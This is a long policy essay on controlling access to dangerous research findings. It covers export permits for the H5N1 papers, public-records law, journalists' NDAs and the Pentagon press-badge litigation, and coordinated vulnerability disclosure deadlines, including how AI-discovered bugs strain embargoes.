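Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* in the spring of 2012, but Fouchier's was not published then because the Dutch government had told him he needed an export permit to send the manuscript to *Science*. The EU's dual-use export regulation listed highly pathogenic H5 viruses and covered technical information sent electronically outside the EU. According to *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017), no European government had previously required a permit for submitting a manuscript to an international journal. The maximum penalty for sending the manuscript without a permit was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

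Fouchier had not yet sent his revised manuscript to *Science*. He told NPR that once the journal had it, it would have a constitutional right to publish it, and that the Dutch government wanted to use export control to prevent this. The government held a closed meeting with scientists and security experts in The Hague. Charatsis's *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* recounts that Fouchier applied for an export permit under protest on 24 April and received it three days later. *Science* published the paper in June.

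Fouchier and his hospital kept contesting the requirement after they had the permit. He claimed the regulation's exemptions for "basic scientific research" and for information "in the public domain". He argued that his team had used already published methods to learn how flu viruses become transmissible, with no specific practical aim.

A court in Haarlem rejected both claims in September 2013. It found that the results went beyond what was publicly known, and took *Science*'s willingness to publish them as a sign that they were new. It also regarded producing an airborne virus as a practical goal. The court said researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research, because states have a duty under a United Nations resolution to stop the spread of biological weapons.

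The court's reasoning on novelty is too broad, since nearly every paper worth publishing contains something new. If novelty is enough to rule out the public domain exemption, the exemption protects researchers only after they have published. The court was more justified in refusing to let researchers classify their own work, but an experiment can have a practical aim and still address a basic question. In 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without settling these points. It held that Fouchier had suffered no damage, since he had his permit, and that the lower court should not have heard the case.

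The Dutch government required an export permit for Fouchier's paper even though he wanted to publish it openly, which would have protected an American. The Dutch exemption for basic research depended on the aim of the work. The other exemption covered only information available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", so a custodian sharing research under an NDA could not rely on it.

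Enemark thinks the Dutch government needed more options than refusing the permit or allowing full publication. He proposes a "permit for targeted export", which would let a researcher send the complete findings to a list of named recipients. One permit would cover everyone on the list, and the government would pay the direct costs of the transfer. This would suit managed access well, because a custodian already has such a list.

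The final step of his proposal is less suitable. The government would send the findings and the list of recipients to every state that has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. This is meant to show that secret research on a deadly virus is not part of a hidden weapons programme. But it would give the details to governments that no custodian had vetted, some of which might be the reason for keeping the findings secret.

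### Public access to records the government holds

A U.S. federal agency that acts as custodian may also have to release the research to the public. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request an agency's records, and the agency must release them unless they are classified or otherwise exempt under the act. The National Academies explain that this applies to information in the government's possession even if someone else owns it. Journalists have used the act to obtain biosafety records and information about research at particular institutions.

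The exemptions cover matters such as personal privacy, trade secrets and law enforcement, but none is specifically for dangerous scientific findings that remain unclassified. An agency holding the bird flu details would have had to fit them into an exemption written for something else. It could have tried to classify them, but the rules exclude basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security. Classification would also have defeated the system's purpose of informing health officials and flu researchers around the world.

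Congress could keep dangerous findings out of public-records releases by passing a law that forbids their disclosure, since the Freedom of Information Act exempts information that another federal statute protects. Congress has already passed laws controlling some unclassified information about nuclear facilities and critical infrastructure. A similar law for biology would have to define dangerous findings narrowly, or agencies could also use it to hide embarrassing safety records.

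An agency answering a public-records request doesn't have to obtain information that only the researchers hold, even if the government paid for the work. A private custodian therefore avoids most of this problem if it keeps the files away from federal agencies. That conflicts with the advice to let signatories report dangers to the authorities, because a restricted file becomes a record that others can request once a regulator receives it. A signatory could describe the danger in writing and let officials read the file without keeping a copy.

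People also use state open-records laws to obtain research information, and many American scientists work at state universities. If a professor at one of them signs the agreement and stores the files on a university computer, the university might receive a request for them. The custodian should ask about open-records requests before sending any files.

### Countries that supply the virus

Restricting the bird flu papers also threatened an international agreement. In 2011, after several years of difficult negotiations, the WHO's member states had adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under it, countries where dangerous flu viruses circulate were to share samples, and those who received them were to share the benefits. Indonesia and other countries had complained that they gave samples and got too little in return.

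The viruses behind both studies came through the WHO's sharing network. If scientists in rich countries kept the results from the countries that had supplied the samples, those countries might stop sending them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the WHO concluded that controlling who received the results would probably have this effect. In March the board warned more generally that redaction could undermine international collaborations. Nobody tested the WHO's prediction, because the papers were published in full, but it is plausible because the framework rested on trust that was already weak.

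An agreement could reduce the problem by guaranteeing access for health laboratories in the countries that provided samples. It would also have to let them use the details in their own surveillance. That may involve telling field staff what to look for, and the details become harder to keep secret as more people learn them.

*Nature* commissioned an independent assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. Its editors, who had been willing to consider selective distribution in 2011, then adopted their policy against it. The editors of *Science*, however, continued to support an international system for giving access to people who needed to know, according to the Congressional Research Service. That makes the journal's acceptance of the IBBIS scheme for Microsoft's data in 2025 less surprising.

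### The botulinum toxin sequence

In 2013, California researchers chose a simpler restriction when they published their discovery of a new botulinum toxin but withheld its sequence. They didn't have to wait to publish until there was an international system for sharing the sequence, and their reason for secrecy ended once scientists found that existing antitoxins worked.

The bird flu papers had no comparable event to wait for. Health laboratories wanted the details immediately so they could look for the same changes in wild viruses, and a delay would have harmed the people the research was meant to help. Temporarily withholding a sequence is reasonable when few people need it and a remedy may soon be available, but redaction without a sharing system is much harder to justify when many people need the information now.

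Redaction doesn't necessarily avoid export law either. If a federal agency decides that the redacted parts of a study should not leave the country, the authors may need a licence before they send those parts to a foreign scientist. Botulinum toxin was one of the 15 agents and toxins in the federal dual-use policy, and the Commerce Department controlled all 15. Authors who keep a sequence to themselves don't need a licence, but a custodian may, because its role is to send files to other people.

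### How much a private custodian avoids

Export controls apply to companies, universities and individual researchers, and private ownership doesn't exempt them. A custodian in Geneva may face more export-control questions than one in Washington. If the material were controlled, the American authors would be exporting it when they first sent it to Geneva, and the custodian might also need permission to send it on to other countries. Swiss law could impose its own requirements. A custodian in Washington would still have to consider the nationality of each person who read the files.

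Whether export controls apply depends largely on whether a particular file counts as controlled technology. For the Microsoft data, someone would have to check each of the 72 proteins, and the code, against the current control lists. Other problems from the bird flu case hardly arise with this data, because the team designed the variants on computers and no country supplied virus samples.

The Congressional Research Service and the National Academies published their detailed accounts of American export law in 2013 and 2017, and the European Union replaced its regulation in 2021. The American accounts explain how a promise of secrecy can lead to a licence requirement, but they are too old to establish what a custodian must do in 2026. A custodian needs current legal advice for its own country, the authors' country and the countries where it expects applicants. It should get that advice before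 the authors agree to restrict anything, because the agreement may end their exemption.

Running the Kampala programmer's software on the custodian's computers may help here too, because the sequences never leave Geneva. The custodian would still need to check that neither the result nor any technical help it gave her counted as controlled information. For applicants who must have the files themselves, the custodian could ask the licensing authority to approve a group of named recipients at once, instead of applying again each time the committee admits someone.

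## When journalists are asked to sign

Reporters may also want to read restricted findings, to check what scientists and companies say about them. Suppose a reporter hears that the patched DNA screening programs miss far more than the 3% of dangerous variants reported in the Microsoft study, and that one supplier never installed the patch. The files at IBBIS could help her test the first claim. If IBBIS is willing to grant her access, she can sign its agreement and read them. She can also refuse to sign and rely on other sources, or a signatory might break the agreement and give her the files.

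### A reporter who signs

In 1982 Dan Cohen, who was active in a Republican campaign for governor of Minnesota, offered reporters from two newspapers court records about a rival candidate for lieutenant governor. One showed a conviction for leaving a shop without paying for $6 worth of sewing materials. The reporters promised to keep Cohen's name secret. Their editors overruled them and named him in the stories, and his employer fired him the same day.

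Cohen sued. The newspapers argued that the First Amendment allowed them to print a fact, and the Minnesota Supreme Court agreed. In *Dan Cohen v. Cowles Media Company* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. The case depended on promissory estoppel, a rule that can make a promise binding without a contract. According to American Journalism Review's *A Source May Hit You With Estoppel*, the rule covers nearly any promise made to get someone to act, if breaking it would be unjust.

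The majority reasoned that Minnesota applied this rule to everyone, and that the newspapers had restricted themselves by making the promise. It left the state's courts to decide whether to restore the $200,000 that a jury had awarded Cohen.

A reporter who signed an NDA and then published the secret would probably have a weaker defence than these newspapers, because the custodian could produce her signature and the exact terms. The ruling also applies to more than promises of anonymity. Zuckoff (1991) reported in *Supreme Court rules on betraying sources' anonymity* that an editor at *The Boston Globe* warned his staff that the ruling covered "almost any agreement reached with a source".

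The ruling is of limited use to a custodian. Cohen could point to a lost job, but the harm from releasing a toxin sequence is hard to value in money. The majority mentioned that a contract could fix the sum, making the payment a cost of acquiring news, but a rich newspaper might then decide that a big story was worth the money. Cohen also sued after publication, so his case doesn't settle whether a court could stop a newspaper from printing something its reporter had promised to keep secret. The Supreme Court did uphold prior review for Snepp, but he had held a position of trust in an intelligence agency.

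Justice Blackmun, dissenting, thought a state could penalise true speech only to serve an interest "of the highest order", and that enforcing the promise to Cohen fell far short of that. His test might suit dangerous research better than the majority's. Preventing a mass poisoning is a much stronger interest than hiding a campaign worker's name, so a court could still penalise a reporter who printed a working method. But she could publish evidence that the custodian had misled the public, even if her agreement forbade it. Under the majority's rule, the First Amendment would not protect her for doing so, so she has to negotiate that exception before she signs.

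### A reporter who refuses

If the reporter refuses to sign, she isn't bound by the agreement. She can read the public paper, interview people whom IBBIS turned away, ask suppliers which software they use, and ask an independent scientist to test it with public tools.

The law protects her well if she publishes what she learns this way. In Cohen's case the Supreme Court repeated an earlier rule that officials may not punish a newspaper for publishing true, lawfully obtained information about a matter of public significance, unless punishment is needed to serve an interest of the highest order. The Court had already applied the rule even to a newspaper that printed a rape victim's name from a police report. A complete recipe for an undetectable toxin might be the rare case that meets the exception, but she would be unlikely to need the recipe to report that a safeguard had failed.

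A journalist who refuses to sign must still obey other laws. The majority noted that reporters may not break into an office, ignore copyright or refuse to answer a grand jury's questions about a crime. Copyright could matter here, because someone probably owns the withheld code.

### A reporter who receives a leak

If a signatory sends the files to a reporter who hasn't signed, only the signatory has broken the agreement. In Cohen v. Cowles Media, the majority doubted that the newspapers had obtained Cohen's name lawfully, because they got it through a promise they didn't keep. That criticism doesn't apply to a reporter who promised nothing.

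In 1971 the U.S. government tried to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that a former Pentagon analyst had leaked. The Supreme Court refused to block publication. In *The New York Times Company v. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recalled that the government never threatened to take away the reporters' credentials. The precedent strongly favours the press, but a court might treat a method for making a toxin differently, because the Pentagon Papers described decisions officials had already made and did not explain how to make a weapon.

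The right to publish doesn't protect the source, because a grand jury could ask a reporter to name the person who sent her the files. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) mentions that the FBI searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, for classified information from a government contractor, although she was not a target of the investigation. It also describes a growing use of court injunctions that bar people, including journalists, from downloading or reporting on stolen data leaked online.

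The reporter would also have the leaked files on her computer without being bound by the storage rules that signatories accept. She could reduce the danger by reporting what the screening programs missed without printing any sequences, and by keeping the files off any computer connected to the internet.

### Why the Constitution binds an agency and not a charity

The First Amendment restrains governments, so the reporter would have no claim under it if IBBIS turned her away because it disliked her last article. It becomes relevant if a private custodian sues her in an American court, because the Supreme Court treats a court's enforcement of a promise as an act of the state. As Cohen's case shows, though, an ordinary law that requires people to keep their promises will usually survive a First Amendment challenge.

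A federal agency has less freedom to restrict reporters once it gives the press access. In 1977 a federal appeals court ruled in the case of Robert Sherrill, a correspondent for *The Nation* whom the White House had denied a press pass for "reasons of security". The court held that, because the White House had chosen to provide press facilities, it could not exclude reporters arbitrarily and had to publish a meaningful standard. A standard based on physical danger to the president would have been specific enough. Under a later ruling, restrictions in such places must also be reasonable and viewpoint-neutral.

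If American national laboratories managed access to dangerous data, as Judd proposes, these limits would apply to how they treated the press. Reporters still couldn't demand the files, since a laboratory that admits only scientists has not opened anything to journalists. But if a laboratory briefed friendly reporters and excluded a critical one, that reporter could challenge the exclusion in court.

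A White House dispute shows how a court might treat such a challenge. In September 2026 President Trump banned CNN, MS NOW and Politico over what he called two years of unfair coverage. Judge Timothy Kelly ordered officials to return the reporters' passes because the reporters had probably not received proper notice or a chance to respond, according to NPR's *Judge orders Trump administration to restore journalists' access to White House* (2026). Government lawyers had argued that the bans protected national security, but Kelly doubted that this was the real motive.

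Kelly seemed less sympathetic in December, when the three organisations asked to return to the Oval Office and Air Force One. Far fewer reporters fit in those places, and he suggested that the public would get the same pictures and accounts whoever was there, according to IBTimes UK's *'Severe Retaliation': CNN, Politico Take Trump Admin Back to Court*. Space would also be limited in a government reading room with two chairs, but his point would be weak there, because a reporter who understands DNA screening could find a flaw in the files that another would miss.

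Dutch law let the government intervene earlier, because Fouchier needed an export permit to send his bird flu manuscript to *Science*. A Dutch scientist who emailed controlled details to our reporter in Chicago might need one too. The American government usually has to persuade a court to stop publication.

### Embargoes and security review

Journals often send reporters papers under embargo so they can understand the work and consult other scientists without rushing to publish first. The milk study shows the weakness of this arrangement for dangerous research, since newsrooms already had the details when a federal official objected.

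An embargo suits the public version of a paper, but restricted sequences should stay out of the press copy because they will still be dangerous when the embargo ends. Reporters also need permission to show the paper to outside scientists who agree to the same embargo. Otherwise the first stories would depend on what the authors say about their own work, and criticism would arrive after most readers had lost interest.

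The American military has a different arrangement for embedded reporters, who live and travel with a unit. Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy, was puzzled by references to non-disclosure agreements for these reporters and asked the Pentagon for a copy. The Pentagon told him that no such agreement existed for access to classified material, as he reported in *Do Embedded Reporters Sign Non-Disclosure Agreements?* (Aftergood, 2006).

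Under guidance from February 2003, a commander could instead offer access to a reporter who agreed to a security review. Reviewers could not make editorial changes and could look only for classified or sensitive information. If they found any, they would ask the reporter to remove it or hold the story until the information was no longer sensitive. The guidance called agreement "strictly voluntary", although a reporter who declined might not get the access. That description is fair if the access is something extra, but much less fair if reporters need it to do their ordinary work.

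| Arrangement | What the reporter accepts | What refusing costs her |
|---|---|---|
| Journal embargo | Waiting until a set time | The advance copy |
| Security review for embedded reporters | A check for classified or sensitive information | Possibly the access that the commander offered |
| Custodian's NDA | Secrecy about the restricted material | The restricted files |
| Pentagon press policy of October 2025 | Rules that let officials revoke her badge for seeking unapproved information | The badge, and with it briefings and conversations inside the building |

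A reporter may refuse to sign any of these, but only refusing the last would keep her out of a building where her colleagues had worked for decades.

### The Pentagon's conditions of 2025

Reporters who wanted a Pentagon badge used to send a letter from their employer and pass a background check. From the early 2000s they also signed a one-page form with simple rules, such as wearing the badge above the waist. In September 2025 the Defense Department, under Secretary Pete Hegseth, announced a much longer set of conditions. It issued the final version on 6 October and gave reporters until 15 October to sign.

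According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, officials could now revoke the badge of anyone they "reasonably determined" to be a security or safety risk. Officials could consider whether a reporter had received, published or solicited "controlled unclassified information", a label that covers 113 categories at the department. Solicitation could include publicly asking the department's staff for tips.

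Michigan Public's *U.S. judge rules against Pentagon restrictions on press coverage* (2026) described the September policy as a pledge not to gather information without official authorisation. The final form required less. Reporters acknowledged that they had read and understood the rules, "even if I do not necessarily agree with such policies and procedures", and waived no legal rights. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, had already told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that signing did not commit anyone to stop gathering news.

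The form was therefore quite different from an NDA. The department couldn't easily sue a reporter for breaking a promise she hadn't made, but it could take her badge. Reporters still had a good reason not to sign, because signing meant declaring that they understood rules that officials themselves struggled to explain.

### Who refused and what they lost

Only one of the 56 outlets in the Pentagon Press Association agreed to sign, according to SEJ's *US Judge Blocks Pentagon Restrictions On Press In New York Times Lawsuit* (2026), which relays a report in *The Guardian*. Those that declined included *The New York Times*, CNN, and conservative outlets such as Fox News, Newsmax, the *Washington Examiner* and the *Daily Caller*.

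Seven *Times* reporters gave up their badges, so they could no longer attend briefings, including one on American strikes on Venezuela, or question officials in person before and after. The paper continued to cover the military, but the government did not dispute in court that this had become harder.

The department then announced a new press corps. Its members included the activists Laura Loomer and James O'Keefe, the podcaster Tim Pool, and Mike Lindell, the head of a pillow company. Lindell promised to make the administration "proud" of his coverage, and Pool said that his outlet did not do investigative reporting. O'Keefe had pleaded guilty to entering federal property under false pretences. Under the policy, this offence made him a presumed security risk, but officials admitted him anyway.

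Officials also treated two requests for tips differently. They told *The Washington Post* that its tip line, which often appeared beside stories on the Pentagon, broke the rules because it targeted military personnel. Loomer had invited tips while announcing her new Pentagon badge, and officials said her request was general and therefore permissible.

### The lawsuit

*The New York Times* and its reporter Julian Barnes sued in December 2025. On 20 March 2026 Judge Paul Friedman struck down the provisions they challenged and ordered the department to return the seven badges.

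Friedman first held that the policy was too vague. A reporter couldn't know which facts the department had approved for release, so she might lose her badge for asking an ordinary question. The government's lawyers replied that the policy only restated criminal law on soliciting illegal disclosures. At the hearing, one of them promised that officials would consider only requests for disclosures that would be crimes, but Friedman found that this contradicted the written policy.

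Friedman also held that the department meant to replace independent reporters with favourable ones. The government pointed out that conservative outlets had also refused to sign. He answered that officials were discriminating by editorial approach rather than politics, favouring outlets willing to publish what the department's leaders wanted. The vagueness finding seems more likely to survive an appeal, because it rests mainly on the policy's wording. The finding about motive depends more on how judges interpret hostile public statements, although there were many of them.

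Three days later the department issued a revised policy that closed the area where reporters had worked, promised them space in an annex and required an official escort for every journalist in the building. On 9 April Friedman ruled that the department had used "slightly different language to achieve the same unconstitutional result", as RCFP reported in *Federal judge* (2026).

On 27 April, an appeals court voted two to one to let the escort rule stand temporarily. The majority thought the department would probably win on this point (Blackburn, 2026, *Federal appeals court allows Pentagon to temporarily require escorts for journalists*). The department's press secretary had argued that unescorted reporters could gather sensitive information by watching officials' movements, though the *Times* said she gave no evidence. Judge Michelle Childs, dissenting, wrote that reporters could hardly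 speak candidly to staff with an escort "looming over their shoulders" (The Spokesman-Review, *Pentagon can temporarily require escorts for journalists*).

The court later again voted two to one to leave the escort rule in place, according to CBS News' *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters*. It heard further argument on 16 November, and one judge accused the department of having "dressed this wolf up in sheep's clothing", according to Dreid's *Media Escort Rule 'Wolf In Sheep's Clothing'* (2026). As of early December, news reports had not mentioned a decision.

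### How a press badge differs from a toxin sequence

The Pentagon's policy could cover nearly any fact that officials had not approved for release, including facts that would merely embarrass them. The public needs many of those facts to judge a war or a defence secretary. Hardly anyone needs the sequence of an altered toxin to judge whether screening companies are doing their job, and a single reader could use it to hurt people.

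Custodians can lose this advantage if they word their agreements vaguely. A ban on disclosing "information that could weaken biosecurity" would be as vague as the White House's "reasons of security" in Sherrill's case. It might cover the number of variants a program missed, the name of a supplier that ignored the patch, or a complaint about the committee. A ban on disclosing the listed sequences and code would be closer to the physical danger standard the court said it would accept.

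Some information is neither a laboratory method nor harmless, such as the name of a supplier that never installed the patch. If a reporter publishes the name, the supplier's customers and regulators learn something they ought to know, but a poisoner also learns where to place an order. The best answer is to keep the name secret until the supplier repairs its software, which ends the danger.

### What readers gain and lose

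Signing can make reporting more accurate. A reporter who has only the public paper must take its authors' word that the rest is dangerous. If she signed and read the withheld files, she could check whether they had held back too much or used safety as an excuse to hide poor results. The custodian could also show her which details to leave out. A reporter with a leaked file and no training in biology might print a harmful detail without realising it.

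A journalist's readers benefit only if she can tell them what she concluded. If the agreement stops her from reporting a failure rate, she may be able to publish less than before she signed, even though she knows more. She might also avoid a later story because she couldn't prove that she got it from another source. Researchers had the same difficulty with Apple's phone.

The threat of a lawsuit can discourage reporting even when nobody sues. Doe and Whittaker surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists between December 2025 and January 2026. About half had received a legal threat, and 44% of all respondents said fear of threats had affected their work. Yet 63% of those threatened did not change or retract anything. The survey was voluntary, so the figures may overstate how common threats are. Doe and Whittaker asked about threats in general, not NDAs, but a signed NDA would make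 a threat more believable. Several respondents said they or their employers had withdrawn work because they lacked legal support or did not want to fight a case, which suggests that freelancers would be the easiest to silence.

Conditions of access can also reward agreeable outlets, as the Pentagon's new press corps shows, but the evidence from Hegseth's press conference in November 2026 is more mixed. TheWrap's *Hegseth Dodges Impeachment Questions, Only Calls on Conservative Outlets at First Presser* reports that he took questions from six conservative outlets but not from the *Times* or the *Post*, whose reporters were in the room. One of the six was Fox News, which had refused to sign in 2025. Its correspondent asked whether the Iran war had cost Republicans the midterm elections. Outlets evidently could be called on without signing, and not all of their questions were easy.

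Refusing also did less harm to each outlet because nearly all of them refused. If half the major outlets had signed, only they could have reported from the briefings. A reporter who alone refuses a custodian's agreement lacks that protection, because a rival may sign the next day and publish first, perhaps with a story the custodian likes better.

### Terms a reporter could accept

A reporter doesn't need the restricted files for most stories, and a custodian shouldn't ask her to sign anything in return for an interview or an answer. If she does need the files, four terms would remove much of the risk, though none works perfectly in the Chicago case.

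**Narrow technical scope.** The agreement should list the sequences and code that she must not reveal. She could then publish the programs' failure rates, her assessment of the study and any criticism of IBBIS. If she learned the unpatched supplier's name from the files, the agreement would have to list it separately and specify when she may use it. The custodian should have no control over her use of the name if she learned it elsewhere.

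**Freedom to seek comment.** A journalist who signs will need a protein expert to tell her whether the study's conclusions are sound, but she can't show the files to an outsider. The custodian could give her the names of several signatories who have no connection with the study and let her speak to them without anyone from IBBIS present. If every qualified signatory helped write the paper, she will get little independent comment this way, and the custodian should give access to an expert whom she chooses and its committee has checked.

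Few serious newspapers would let the subject of a story approve it, but a custodian has good reason to check for a toxin sequence before publication. The security review used for embedded reporters is a useful compromise. The reporter would send IBBIS only the passages that describe the method, so IBBIS wouldn't see what she wrote about its conduct. It could object only to details on the agreed list. It should have two or three working days to do so, because the 60 days that might suit a scientific manuscript would be too long for a news story.

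The reporter and IBBIS may still disagree. If the reporter makes the final decision, one mistake could make the method public permanently. Giving that decision to IBBIS would turn the check into a veto. An outside reviewer named by both sides in the agreement could decide within a day and would need to see only the disputed sentences and the list.

An agreement to withhold the supplier's name should have a fixed end date. The supplier could have 30 days, for example, to install the patch, after which the reporter could name it whether or not it had. Without a date, a supplier could keep its name out of the news by doing nothing. The same rule would be reckless for the sequences, because a toxin is still harmful after 30 days. For them, the agreement should set a date on which someone must review the restriction, and let the reporter say that it still exists.

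A reporter who signs should tell her readers that she did, and on what terms, so they can judge what she may have left out. A custodian that wants credible coverage should offer every outlet the same agreement and give written reasons when it turns one away. The Constitution can require something similar of a federal agency that admits the press, but reporters dealing with a private custodian have to rely on its promise, which is best made publicly and before the first reporter applies.

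## How software security handles embargoes and leaks

Software researchers have long used fixed end dates like the one suggested for the supplier's name. Their practice, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, is responsible disclosure applied to flaws in programs. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteer project that maintains the program. The vendor writes a patch and releases it to users, and then the finder publishes the details. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such reports since 1988. Its guide, *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, reduces the process to repeatedly asking what to do with the information and who else to tell. The process ends when there is nothing more to do and no one else to tell.

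Keeping a flaw secret before publication protects users, who are safer if the patch reaches them before attackers learn of the flaw. Secrecy also suits a vendor that would rather not do the work. Google Project Zero (2019) says that for over a decade its researchers let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed. If the finder sets a deadline, the vendor can no longer prolong the secrecy by doing nothing.

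### Deadlines of 90, 45 and 14 days

Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to patch a vulnerability before publishing the details. If a patch comes out in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. A vendor that commits to releasing a patch within two weeks after the deadline can get a short extension.

| When the vendor releases a patch | When Project Zero normally publishes the details |
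|---|---|
| Day 40 | Day 70 |
| Day 90 | Day 120 |
| Day 100, promised before the deadline | Day 120 |
| No patch by day 90 and none promised by day 104 | Day 90 |

If a vendor misses the deadline without promising a fix, the details are published a month earlier than if it had just met the deadline, which gives vendors a strong incentive to finish on time. If attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor has only seven days.

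In July 2025, Project Zero announced that within about a week of each report it would publicly name the vendor and product and give the date the deadline expires (Willis, 2025). It still withholds the technical details. The team hopes the early notice will help companies that build on the vendor's software prepare their own updates.

The trial was still running in November 2026. At that time, *Reporting Transparency*, Google Project Zero's public list of its reports, showed six flaws that had passed the deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Pixel phones or Android software. Their inclusion suggests that the team is independent of its employer. The team also keeps its unpublished reports from the rest of Google, so the company gets no head start in protecting its own services.

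The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) acts as a go-between for finders and vendors. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is to publish details of a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It announced this deadline on a security mailing list in 2000 and has kept it since (CERT/CC, 2000). The centre may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, or later if the repair requires a change to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. It negotiates dates with vendors but makes the final decision itself. Before publication, it shares the information with trusted people who can help with the solution, including other vendors, outside experts and operators of critical infrastructure.

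The shortest of the three deadlines applies to the largest group of readers. Many organisations publish their own versions of the Linux operating system, called distributions. A flaw in the shared code affects all of them, so they need to prepare patches at the same time. They do this on a private mailing list, linux-distros, run by the security project Openwall. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* limits secrecy to 14 days, preferably fewer than seven. The period starts with the first message to the list, even if nobody has written a patch.

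The list's rules resemble the terms of an NDA:

- Members may use the information only to fix their own distribution or, in rare cases, to protect its most essential servers.
- They may tell a colleague only if that person needs to know for one of these tasks and has accepted the same terms.
- They may not hint at the flaw, even by sending customers an unexplained fix.
- A member who leaks must immediately tell the finder and the list, then investigate and report how far the information spread.

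To join the list, a distribution must serve users outside its own organisation and show that for at least a year it has released security fixes within ten days of the flaws becoming public. A current member or a long-standing participant in the public discussions must vouch for the applicant. Openwall's members debate each application in public, so outsiders can see who asked to join and why others objected. IBBIS could not realistically debate every scientist's research plans in public, but it could publish its reasoning about types of applicant.

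Openwall's policy relies on members' need for future warnings to deter leaks, and sets no financial penalty. A distribution expelled from the list would learn about later flaws at the same time as attackers. The threat of losing these warnings is a much stronger incentive than a custodian of one dataset can offer.

Project Zero declines most requests to share its reports under embargo. The team says that such sharing has led to more leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. However, it works mostly with single vendors, whereas no one organisation can repair a Linux flaw everywhere.

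### The case for publishing at once

Supporters of full disclosure would skip the private stage and publish everything about a flaw as soon as they find it. They argue that attackers may already know about the flaw, and that users who hear of it can switch off the program or block the attack while they wait for a fix. Publication also embarrasses the vendor into acting. Many people came to this view after dealing with vendors that ignored private reports, and the decade of slow fixes that Project Zero describes suggests they were partly right.

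CERT/CC accepts part of the argument for full disclosure. It says that finders who see no responsible way to publish often feel they must publish anyway to force the vendor to act. But it thinks that announcing a flaw nobody is exploiting may harm the public, and that its 45-day deadline is already demanding for a large organisation. A deadline keeps most of the pressure that full disclosure creates while giving a willing vendor time to finish a fix.

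Vendors have met nearly all of Project Zero's deadlines. Between February 2015, when it introduced the two-week extension, and July 2025, the team closed 1,927 reports. Vendors fixed 1,629 of the flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. The team published the remaining 60, about 3%, without a patch. It also says that one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years. The team has no comparison group, and vendors had other reasons to improve, so it's hard to tell how much the deadlines contributed. But if the deadlines were unworkable, vendors would have missed far more than 3% of them.

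Others object that those 60 disclosures put users at risk. Project Zero replies that it usually reveals only one part of what an attack requires, and that an attacker skilled enough to build the rest could find another way in. The argument is reasonable for flaws that are difficult to exploit, but if it held for every flaw, there would be little reason to wait 90 days before disclosing one. The team itself says that opportunistic attackers look for published flaws that need little extra work.

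Copy Fail, a flaw that let ordinary users take full control of most Linux systems built since 2017, was closer to that kind. The security company Theori found it with an AI tool and reported it to the Linux kernel's security team in March 2026. CyberScoop reports that Theori later published the flaw with a working demonstration, and that the American cybersecurity agency added it to a catalogue of flaws that attackers were known to use. The listing is a reason to delay the demonstration even when the description has to be published right away, though it doesn't prove that publication caused the attacks.

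When an embargo ends, Openwall requires the finder to publish enough detail for the public to repair the flaw. The finder may hold back a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack, but Openwall encourages finders to post it one to 30 days later and to say in advance when they will.

### What changed when AI began finding flaws

An embargo assumes that few people know about the flaw. In 2026, some people who run embargoes stopped believing this. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, had a 90-day limit on embargoes and more reports than his teams could handle privately. In April, he wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) that he was tempted to assume anyone could easily rediscover a flaw found with a large language model, and to stop embargoing such flaws.

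Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, proposed making this a rule for the kernel, the core of the system. Tarreau (2026), the maintainer who was redrafting the kernel's instructions, replied in *Documentation* that the rule would help the security team a lot, though he had reservations. Under the current instructions, people who used AI to find a bug "must treat it as public". The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* bases this on the team's experience that several researchers tend to find such bugs at around the same time, often on the same day.

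Private handling had made the duplication worse. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*, finders couldn't see what others had already reported, so maintainers spent their time pointing people to patches from weeks earlier. Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer who took part in Stanley's discussion, listed the developers of three widely used internet address servers among those who seemed to agree with him.

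The kernel's rule still allows finders to withhold some details. Its drafters asked them not to post the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, and to say only that they have one. The public learns that the flaw exists and where it is, while the maintainers get the reproducer, which would save an attacker the most time.

Tarreau said in Stanley's discussion that he had predicted the end of embargoes months earlier. He now leaves unnecessary details out of his patch notes and releases the patches quickly. Yves-Alexis Perez objected (quoted in Greg KH, 2026) that this also hides a patch's importance from the distributions that need to pass it on. Nobody has time to study every change in every project, so distributions miss some. Leaving a patch unexplained is also a weak form of secrecy, because anyone can read the patch and attackers have more reason than a busy volunteer to work out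 what it repairs.

AI has also made deadlines harder to meet. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November it had disclosed to maintainers 5,087 vulnerabilities that its Claude models had found in 680 open-source projects. It knew of patches for 629, about 12%. Many of the reports may have been recent, and maintainers don't always announce their fixes. But even if only 3% of the flaws went unpatched by the deadline, the same share as with Project Zero, a strict deadline would make about 158 unpatched flaws public.

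Project Zero defends its deadlines partly on the grounds that it publishes very few flaws without a patch. That defence is weaker when a single company can report thousands of flaws. If volunteer maintainers can't keep up, the deadline penalises them and their users for a shortage of labour that pressure can't fix. Finders could help by sending a tested patch with each report or by limiting how many reports they send at once.

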